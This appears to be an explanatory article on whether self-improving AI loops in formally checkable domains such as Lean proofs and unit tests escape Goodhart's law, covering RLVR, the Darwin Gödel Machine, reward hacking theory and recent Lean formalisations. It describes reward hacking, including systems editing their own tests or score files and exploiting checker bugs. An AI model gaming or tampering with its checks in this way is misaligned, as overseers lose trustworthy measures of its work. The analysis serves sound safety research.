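# Whether self-improvement in formally verifiable domains escapes Goodhart degradation

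## Measures, checkers and self-improving loops

A self-improving AI system changes itself based on its own results. It produces something, such as a proof, a program or a new version of its own code. A measure scores the output, the system keeps or strengthens whatever scored well, and the loop repeats. Researchers often build these loops in mathematics and programming because a computer can score the results there without a human judge.

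People disagree about how long such a loop can run before it goes wrong. Some think that any measure stops reflecting what people wanted if a loop optimises it hard enough, so scores rise while real quality does not. Others think that a proof checker, a set of tests or a simulator gives a signal that optimisation cannot corrupt.

### Goodhart's law

The worry that scores can stop reflecting quality is older than modern AI, and its usual name, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks trying to control inflation began to target the money supply. Each bank tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, especially for the aggregates the banks had targeted, according to a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's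 law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people hoping to use it for control. The same account describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, though people now sometimes cite it as though it were a theorem.

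The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audit in British universities.

Suppose the owner of a car dealership wants profit and notices that good months are months with many sales, so she starts paying each salesperson by the number of cars sold. The salespeople cut prices until some cars sell at a loss, and the number of cars sold is no longer a fair guide to profit. In this example, the number of cars sold is the measure, or proxy, and profit is the intended goal.

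Selection alone can cause Goodhart degradation in an AI loop, even without a motive to game the measure. The loop keeps attempts that score high, so if some can score well without serving the goal, it keeps those too.

### One loop, three forms

Most self-improving systems share the same cycle:

1. The system generates attempts at a task.
2. A checker (also called a verifier), which is a program that accepts or rejects attempts, gives a verdict on each. Some systems use a graded score instead, such as the share of tests passed.
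3. The process reinforces the successful attempts, or keeps them and discards the rest.
4. The changed system generates the next round.

Self-improving loops differ in what they change from round to round. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, describe an AI agent as a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a scaffold, the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model. They count a change to either part as self-improvement only if the agent's own activity produces the signal for it and the change lasts beyond the current task. Changing the weights is slow and expensive and affects everything the model does, while changes to the scaffold are quicker and easier to undo.

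The best-known way of changing the weights in verifiable domains is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024). Developers had commonly trained a second neural network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking program. For a mathematics question with a known answer, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write the reward as R(x, y), which equals 1 if the checker accepts answer y to question x and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the weights to raise the average of R over questions and sampled answers, which is the probability that the checker accepts.

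In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek started from a base model and skipped the usual training on worked examples. They rewarded correct final answers and did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In their earlier preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), they describe a reward that gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could read it. The team avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, which means raising the measured reward in a way that does not serve, or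 harms, the intended goal.

Other loops keep the language model's weights fixed and let an agent edit its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, began with a simple coding agent. In each round, the process picked an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That agent examined the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The process then tested the new version on a coding benchmark and added it to the archive if it still ran and could still edit code. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repair tasks, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues say the design assumes that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding ability, and so a better ability to self-modify. Goodhart's law is a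 reason to doubt that assumption once the process selects agents by their scores.

A loop can also train a model on its own filtered outputs. In *STaR* (2022), Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning on many questions with known answers. When the model got an answer wrong, they gave it the right one and asked for reasoning that led there. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended correctly, and repeated the process. In the notation of *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a piece of reasoning enters the training set only if its final answer â equals the known answer a. RLVR uses the same check, but here it selects the training data.

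Zelikman and colleagues found two limits early on. The starting model has to do better than chance, and GPT-2, an early language model, could not start improving even on arithmetic. The filter also checks only the final answer, so a lot of poor reasoning gets through when guesses are often right, as with yes-or-no questions.

### What a checker's verdict means

"Accepted" means something different for a proof, a program and a simulated design.

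A proof checker tests proofs written in a formal language. Someone writes a statement in that language, such as that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the system submits a proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks whether every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement is true exactly as written, for all even numbers, provided that the axioms are consistent and the kernel has no bugs.

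Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A test of a sorting program might supply the list 3, 1, 2 and expect 1, 2, 3. Passing shows only that the program gave the right output on the tested inputs. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass this test. Comparing final answers in RLVR is much like running a unit test with a single case.

A simulator computes how a design would behave and compares the result with a threshold. For example, an engineer might require a footbridge to sag less than five centimetres under a ten-tonne load. If the simulator accepts a design, the modelled bridge met that limit under the modelled load. The result accounts for wind and bad welds only if somebody included them in the model.

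### Soundness, specification and accepted error

In all three examples, the checker has a specification, which is a precise statement of what it checks. The specifications are the formal theorem, the set of tests, and the threshold together with the simulated physics. A checker is sound if it never accepts an attempt that violates its specification.

Soundness relates the checker to the specification, but the people running the loop usually care about the intended goal, such as a program that sorts every list. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 meets the specification in the example, so a sound checker accepts it even though it is useless. An accepted error is an attempt that passes the checker but fails the intended goal. Accepted errors can arise because the checker has a fault or because the specification leaves out part of what people meant.

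| | Meets the intended goal | Fails the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | Correct acceptance: the loop reinforces good work | Accepted error (false acceptance): the loop reinforces bad work |
| **Checker rejects** | False rejection: the loop throws good work away | Correct rejection: the loop discards bad work |

A false rejection mostly wastes effort, since the system has to find another attempt that passes. But if a checker keeps rejecting one style of correct answer, it will also push the system away from that style. A false acceptance makes the system a little more likely to repeat the same error in the next round.

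Designers can often trade one for the other. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that a gate that requires such proofs approves only improvements if its proof system is sound, but that, for programs in general, it must miss infinitely many real improvements. (They call a gate "sound" if it accepts only genuine improvements, which is a stronger sense than the one above.) Zhang and colleagues judged such proofs impossible in practice and used benchmark tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine instead. Their system runs, but it can accept errors.

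### Corruption, plateau and narrowing

When people say that a self-improving loop "degrades", they may have any of three failures in mind.

Goodhart's law describes corruption, in which the measure diverges from the goal. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the checker accepts 300 of the answers, of which 270 are correct and 30 are errors. After more training, the checker accepts 400, of which 240 are correct and 160 are errors. The measure rises from 30% to 40% while true accuracy falls from 27% to 24%. This stage, where the measure still rises but the goal falls, is called overoptimisation. Moya and colleagues explain it by splitting the probability of acceptance into p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H is the probability of an accepted error. (For simplicity, they assume the checker never rejects a correct answer.) RLVR increases the sum, and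 its objective does not distinguish between the two parts.

Corruption can occur without anything that looks like cheating. Moser and colleagues construct a case that needs only a time limit. The starting program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the limit, so it scores 0. Each revision makes the program solve one more task within the limit but stop solving another entirely. After the first revision it scores 1 and solves nine tasks; after the fifth it scores 5 and solves five. Every revision passes the gate, as its specification requires, because the score rises each time. This counts as a loss only if slow answers have some value to the people running the loop, which they often do. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

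A plateau is a different failure, in which improvement stops because the measure no longer separates better work from worse, but earlier gains remain. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, who build self-editing agents, call the test a ceiling that the agent cannot climb past. In their long runs with a fixed evaluation, the search stalled once every candidate looked about the same, which left no useful signal for choosing between them. Harder tasks can restore the signal, and mathematics has plenty of them, but tasks that are too hard also provide too little signal. GPT-2's failure to start on arithmetic is an example, since a loop that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to reinforce.

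Narrowing, a loss of variety in a model's outputs, can happen even if the checker makes no mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question with correct answer A 60% of the time, a different correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 20% of the time. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the average reward is 0.8. In the simplest model of training, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities. Each score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The score of A then rises at 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and that of B at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while the wrong answer's score falls at 0.16. Accuracy improves, but A also becomes more likely relative to B, even though the checker rates them equally. In a real model the answers share weights, so the effect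 may be weaker or stronger. The narrowing matters if a later, harder problem needs the approach behind B.

The archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine is partly a guard against this sort of loss. Every agent in it, even a mediocre one, has some chance of being selected. Zhang and colleagues found that the full system did better than a version without the archive, which always built on its latest agent. The result comes from one system on coding benchmarks, but it suggests that discarding variety can hurt performance.

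The two sides of the dispute are often talking about different failures. The claim that a sound proof checker cannot be gamed is about corruption. A run that stalls after a month does not refute it, because the measure and the goal stopped rising at the same time. But even a checker that never errs does not guarantee that a loop will keep finding new things.

In every loop of this kind, the checker accepts some share of attempts, and some share meets the intended goal. Optimisation acts directly on the share accepted. It is an open question under what conditions more optimisation against the checker keeps increasing the share that meets the goal.

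## The case that every loop corrupts its own measure

The pessimistic answer to that question is that no such conditions last. People who hold this view grant that a loop may do real good for a while, but they expect its scores and the quality of its work to separate in the end. They reason from three premises:

1. Any measure differs from the intended goal somewhere, so some possible outputs score well and serve the goal badly.
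2. Optimisation finds high scores wherever they lie, because it responds only to the score.
3. A stronger optimiser reaches more of the possible outputs, including those where the measure and the goal differ.

If all three hold, a loop that keeps getting stronger will eventually raise its score at the goal's expense. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, says that optimisation "amplifies slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want." The argument has more force for self-improvement because a self-improving loop that works makes its own optimiser stronger, whereas a central bank does not become more capable by targeting the money supply.

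### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which do not all require the same flaw in the measure. Here, a measure is exact if its score always matches an attempt's real value for the goal. A pass/fail checker is exact if it accepts every attempt that meets the goal and rejects all others.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose each attempt's score is its real quality plus a random error. The top scorer probably has high quality, but it probably also had a lucky error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if quality and error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an attempt's expected quality is its score multiplied by Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If the two variances are equal, a score of 4 predicts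 a quality of 2, and a score of 6 predicts 3. High scores overstate quality, but a higher score still predicts better work. With an exact measure, the error variance is zero, so the fraction is 1 and the score equals the quality.

Errors that do not follow a bell curve can do more harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of quality and error, and finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors are more common than huge successes, and the correlation between score and quality turns negative among the top scores. A bug that occasionally awards an enormous score would be such an error. A pass/fail checker is less vulnerable because a bug can only give a bad attempt the same pass that a good one gets.

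Extremal Goodhart occurs, even without random noise, when selection for high scores pushes the system into unusual territory where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for. Gao and colleagues describe a learned version, in which a reward model trained on data where longer answers were always better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. A measure that is exact on every possible output is immune, but people usually judge a checker by the outputs they have seen, and being exact on those is not enough.

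*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* describes regressional and extremal failures as over-optimisation mistakes that people should be able to avoid. That is plausible for a company setting sales targets, which can stop optimising, but less reassuring for a loop that people build to keep optimising.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on the world changes how the measure relates to the goal. Someone who uses wind measurements to place windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. In a cruder case, a teacher raises the class's marks by altering the mark sheet. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this requires no uncertainty or misunderstanding, so it can ruin a measure that was previously exact. The software equivalent is a system that edits its own tests or the file that stores its score.

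Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. Such agents work through the other three mechanisms, by seeking out extreme cases, exploiting noise or changing the causal structure. An adversary who faces an exact measure therefore has to tamper with it. If the measure is exact and the loop can influence it only by submitting attempts, none of the four mechanisms applies.

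### When a measure is safe to optimise

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which measures are safe however an optimiser pursues them. In their setting, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. J(π) is the average total reward that policy π earns, with later rewards usually counting for less.

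Two reward functions are *hackable* if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). If no such pair of policies exists, the two functions are *unhackable*. They are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order. A reward function is *trivial* if every policy earns the same return under it.

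"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

A simple version of the proof uses policies that can pick a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both. Consider mixtures that play the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy matches one mixture on the proxy and one on the true reward. If it matched λ = 0.7 on the proxy but λ = 0.5 on the true reward, it would beat the mixture at λ = 0.6 on the proxy and lose to it on the true reward, which contradicts the assumption. So the two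 values of λ must agree for every policy, and the two rewards give the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues also prove the result for policies that choose afresh at every step, which is harder.

A small programming example shows why randomness matters. Suppose a model can write a correct program, a program that passes the tests but fails in use, or a program that fails the tests. The tests score these 1, 1 and 0, while their real worth is 1, 0 and 0. If the model must always write the same kind of program, the tests never reverse the true order, though they wrongly tie the first two kinds. But a model that writes the correct program 80% of the time and one that fails the tests 20% of the time gets 0.8 on both measures, while a model that always writes the program that only passes the tests gets 1 on the tests and 0 on real worth. The tests therefore rank the worse model higher. Language models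 usually sample their answers, which makes them stochastic policies, so a checker that accepts even one kind of error is hackable in this sense.

The theorem also applies when we consider only policies that already score near the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is safe, but rewarding it for the attic alone is not, because cleaning just the attic then outranks cleaning both other rooms.

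People often shorten the theorem to "every useful proxy is hackable". That leaves out the case where the proxy is equivalent to the true return, and the opposing view depends on that case. Moya and colleagues apply the definition to checkers by treating acceptance as the proxy and correctness as the true return. If a checker accepts all correct answers and nothing else, the probability of acceptance equals the probability of correctness, so no change of policy can raise one and lower the other. The theorem does not show that such checkers exist, but it gives no reason to doubt that they do.

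A checker can also be useful without being equivalent to the goal. One that never accepts a wrong answer but rejects some correct ones is still hackable under the definition, which puts it in the same class as checkers that reward nonsense. For example, a model that always gives correct answers in a style the checker rejects has an acceptance rate of zero. It could raise that rate to 20% by giving acceptable correct answers a fifth of the time and wrong answers otherwise, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 20%. But since every accepted answer is correct, accuracy can never be lower than the acceptance rate, so a model with 95% acceptance is at least 95% accurate.

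Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any reversal between two policies, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. They note that a system learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give a low rank to a policy that did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one that optimises the proxy and a reference policy. This tests whether optimisation left the system worse than the reference, which is closer to what someone running a loop wants to know.

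### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

How often real training makes such a bad move is an empirical question. The best-known measurements are from 2022 and concern learned reward models, which RLVR replaces with a checking program. Gao and colleagues, using models from the GPT-3 family, found human judgements too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and its "gold" score counted as the truth. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

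They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the weights stay the same. In reinforcement learning (RL), the proxy's scores change the weights. For both, the team recorded the KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero when the model's answers have the same distribution as at the start and grows as they move away. With d for the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

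- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the setup, and the logarithm is natural. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising.

The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are illustrative values and not taken from the experiments, the peak is at d = 2. The gold score there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, or one standard deviation above the starting average, and the divergence is d² = 4. Best-of-n sampling has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak falls at about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d is about 3.16 and the gold score drops to 0.66. With about 24 million, d is 4 and the gold score is back to zero, so the answer the proxy scores highest is no better on average than one picked at random.

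Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They attribute the gap between the proxy's slope and the coefficient a mainly to regressional Goodhart, and the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart. Bell-curve noise alone could not have produced the decline in gold score, because under that model gold score always rises with proxy score.

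Some of their other results fit the third premise less well. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. So a more capable model was not automatically a more dangerous optimiser, at least for the two sizes they tried. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the measure can improve as well as the system it measures.

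Refreshing the measure should also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new proxy on fresh judgements k times during optimisation would add b·d·log k to the RL curve, if a and b stay constant and the distances add up. This implies a peak k times as far out and k times as high. They did not test this and expected it to break down beyond some value of k.

Later work has supported the general picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. In their model, true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and no policy can gain more than σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),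 where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, the 300,000 comparisons in their largest dataset would cap the gain at about 5.16σ, and doubling the data would raise that only to 5.29σ.

That cap is a plateau, and it exists because a fixed set of comparisons contains limited information about which answers are good. A checking program, by contrast, supplies new information each time it examines a new attempt. The 2022 curves have the same limitation as evidence about formal domains. They describe what happens when a loop optimises a learned guess about quality, and proof checkers and unit tests are not learned guesses.

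### Self-improvement against benchmarks

In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), the writer Tom Reed applies Goodhart's law to the prospect of AI systems that carry out AI research. He imagines a data centre full of automated researchers with little contact with the rest of the economy. They could judge only from benchmark results whether a new algorithm had produced a better successor. Reed argues that a system that improved itself this way "would only appear to be approaching superintelligence", because its gains would not carry over outside the lab. His joke example is a future model that uses a test of becoming president to judge whether its successor would be any better at winning a real election.

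As his main evidence, Reed writes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench submissions that automatic graders accept. This shows a large gap between measure and goal, but on its own it does not show that optimisation widens the gap. If half of the accepted patches were unusable at every stage, raising acceptance from 40% to 80% would still raise the share of all patches that are usable from 20% to 40%. The loop would be making real progress, though its score would overstate the number of usable patches. For Reed's conclusion to follow, the usable share of accepted patches would have to fall as acceptance rises. He says that scores can rise without maintainers merging a larger share of the work, which would be such a case, but a single figure for the gap cannot show that this happens.

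His target is also narrower than his title suggests. He doubts that automated AI research will quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, partly because he thinks skills need practice on real problems. He treats coding as an exception because the text of a program is the work itself, not a description of it. A system that kept improving only at proving theorems would be consistent with all his claims. Reed also warned readers that he was making "bombastic claims", often flippantly, so the essay is best read as a conjecture.

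### How much of "eventually" is proved

Almost any test suite or learned reward model differs from the goal somewhere, but an exact checker does not. The closest thing to a general theorem comes from Moser and colleagues, who studied automatic gates that approve or reject changes to a program. For programs in general, no gate that always returns a decision can approve every real improvement and reject everything else, even if its designers know exactly what they want. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. Adding randomness to the gate does not help, and hiding its code only makes such a program harder to write.

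This result is weaker than the corruption argument needs. It implies that the gate must make some mistake, but that mistake can always be a false rejection, which does not corrupt the measure. The result also concerns what programs do when they may run for any length of time, but a computer can check in finite time whether a given formal proof follows the rules.

Optimisation responds only to the score, almost by definition, but "wherever they lie" goes too far. RL can reinforce an accepted error only if the system produces it, and early on the system's outputs are close to the starting model's. Even an error that does appear may not spread. In the softmax model described earlier, a rare accepted error would lose ground to a common correct answer. Moya and colleagues find that the share of errors among accepted answers grows under some conditions and shrinks under others.

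The third premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is mixed. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful step exists among the possible policies, but not that training will take it. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built flawed rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. That is often enough to worry about, but it doesn't show that every loop corrupts its own measure.

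None of these results shows that a loop must start to decline after enough rounds. A loop with a fixed set of tasks could end with a system that answers all of them correctly, so that acceptance is 100% and there is nothing left to exploit. The better argument for eventual decline is that self-improving systems move on to new tasks and try new kinds of output, so each round is another chance to find an accepted error that raises the system's score. If the chance were 1% in every round, independently, the probability of finding no such error in 500 rounds would be less than 1%. But this depends on the chance staying above some floor. If the people running the loop kept repairing the checker, and the chance halved each round from the same 1%, the total risk over any number of rounds would be no more than 2%.

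If a checker is exact and the loop cannot alter it, the chance of corruption is zero in every round, so the argument does not apply. Its defenders can reply that exact checkers are rare, since hardly anyone's goal is just a valid proof of a given statement. That may well be true, but it does not show that optimisation makes an exact checker less accurate.

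## The case that formal checkers are exempt

The opposing view assumes an exact checker, which accepts every correct answer and rejects every incorrect one. Any model's acceptance rate then equals its accuracy, however long it trains, so a stronger optimiser cannot raise one without raising the other.

The argument extends to checkers that are nearly exact. The acceptance rate and the accuracy can differ by at most the probability that the model gives an answer the checker misjudges, either by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. If that probability is 1%, an acceptance rate of 80% means an accuracy between 79% and 81%.

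Training can raise that 1%, and critics expect it to. Defenders of formal checkers have three separate reasons for thinking it will stay small:

- In some domains D is empty, because the checker's verdict is the goal itself.
- In others the checker has faults, but it is a plain program that no answer can flatter or persuade, so the faults are hard to exploit.
- Where errors do come to light, people may fix them faster than the loop learns to use them.

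Even if D is empty, the loop must be unable to edit the checker. The tasks must also stay comparable from round to round, because a loop that moves to easier questions can raise its acceptance rate without getting better at anything.

### Running programs against guessing at them

In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) compared an exact measure with a learned one on a toy problem that involved no language model. For each of 60 tasks, they drew a hidden four-step program built from six operations on whole numbers (add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square). A candidate program's true reward was the share of eight input-output pairs that it reproduced. One selector ran every candidate and picked the one with the highest share. The other used a small regression model, fitted to 1,000 scored random programs per task, to predict each candidate's reward without running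 it, based on its length and the operations and pairs of operations it contained.

With a single candidate, both selectors averaged a true reward of 0.079. With 2,048 candidates, the selector that ran programs reached 0.831. The learned selector's score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the true reward of the candidates it chose peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.104 at 2,048.

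The rising curve was guaranteed, because the first selector's score was the true reward, and the best of a larger pool is on average at least as good as the best of a smaller one. That half of the result illustrates the equality argument but doesn't test it. The falling curve could have come out differently, and it did when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the comparison in a space of about ten billion programs. There, a similarly simple learned selector levelled off (0.191 with 256 candidates and 0.184 with 4,096, a difference within the noise), while a stronger one was still improving at 4,096, where it reached 0.357. So a learned measure does not always collapse, at least under the amount of selection they could apply.

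Another experiment in the original toy domain used a search that tries to maximize the score directly. At each of 250 steps, it tries 16 small changes to a program and moves to the highest-scoring version. With the learned score, the search soon got stuck on programs with a true reward of 0.178, but with the score from running the program, it reached 0.869. Defenders of exact checkers expect this pattern in general because, in their view, an exact measure has no errors to exploit, so a search can raise its score only by doing the task better.

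### When the verdict is the goal

The rules of chess define winning, so a program that delivers checkmate has met the goal. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in 2018, started from random play, given only the rules of chess, shogi and Go. Its neural network took a position and returned a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search used both to look several moves ahead, and usually chose better moves than the network would have alone. AlphaZero played against itself using this search, and after each game, training adjusted the network to better predict the moves the search had chosen and the game's result. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

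AlphaZero's network learns to estimate the value of a position, and the search optimises against that estimate. Optimising against a learned estimate also went wrong in the reward-model experiments of 2022, but in AlphaZero's case every finished game supplies a true result. If the network overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it, AlphaZero loses from it, and the next round of training lowers the estimate.

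However, AlphaZero's training games measure only how well it beats opponents like itself, which is narrower than strength against any opponent. KataGo, a Go program that reached superhuman strength largely through similar self-play, later lost most of its games to an opponent that researchers had trained to find its weaknesses. The rules determined every result correctly, but winning in training did not ensure that KataGo could beat every opponent.

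DeepMind extended the method to mathematics with AlphaProof, which works in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose kernel checks formal proofs. A language model first translated a large collection of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, one step at a time, and every proof that Lean accepted became training data for the network that suggested steps. Reddy M and Karmakar put the number of translated problems in the millions and treat the system as an existence proof that self-improvement works when the checker is sound. Even a mistranslated problem can provide useful training data, because a valid proof of an unintended statement can still teach the network how to prove things.

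AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved, after people had formalized the problems by hand. A separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training during the attempt on variations it had generated, and it took up to three days, far longer than contestants get. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. With a proof checker, such a failure shows up as a missing proof, whereas a system trained to win a judge's approval might have produced a persuasive but wrong one.

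### Proofs too long for people to read

In 2026 checking by Lean began to replace human review of very large results. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a serious gap, and he took another year to repair it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of agents running its model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days in August 2026. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics.

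A companion report, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says the final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 10.5 million lines excluding generated boilerplate. People occasionally suggested priorities, but they wrote no new mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line goal. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders. Two separate programs confirmed the result.

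The excerpts from Claude's working notes contain many mistakes. On the third day, one agent had to drop its planned proof of a lemma after another pointed out that a claim it relied on was false. A learned judge might have given credit for a confident false claim, but here the claim could only waste time, because the kernel would not accept a proof that depended on it.

The Fermat proof followed a known argument for a theorem that mathematicians already accepted, so a fault in Lean would not have misled anyone about whether the theorem is true. The Riemann Hypothesis was a harder test because it was still open. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis he had developed with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean.

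The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), stated their "full confidence" that the proof is correct. They had checked four things:

1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted.
2. The files compile without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
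4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accept the proof.

The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them. For two of these checkers, there is also a mathematical guarantee that no false proof can get through, assuming that set theory is consistent. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) logged one independent kernel taking 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another taking just over three minutes on 64. The extra kernels were useful because Alpöge's files used Lean 4.33.1, one of the versions with a bug that let a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem appear to pass, as Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026).

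Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors. Formal recognition will take longer. According to the same article, the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million prize for the Riemann Hypothesis requires a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. By early December the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

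The kernel's verdict is very nearly the goal for someone who wants to know whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true, but only a proxy for someone who wants to know why. Alpöge's proof passes the kernel but does not yet provide much of that explanation. Lean does not check whether a proof is clear. Failed early efforts make up about 7% of the lines in the Fermat proof, excluding boilerplate, and do not affect its validity.

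Neither project was a self-improving loop in the full sense, because nothing in the published accounts suggests that Lean's verdicts changed Claude's weights during the work. The projects do provide evidence about how well the checker holds up under heavy search. The Fermat run alone used about six billion tokens (the word fragments that a model writes) in search of a proof Lean would accept, and the resulting proof also passed checks by separate programs. This is a demanding test of the checker, but it is far from proving that more search could never find a flaw.

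### A checker that cannot be flattered

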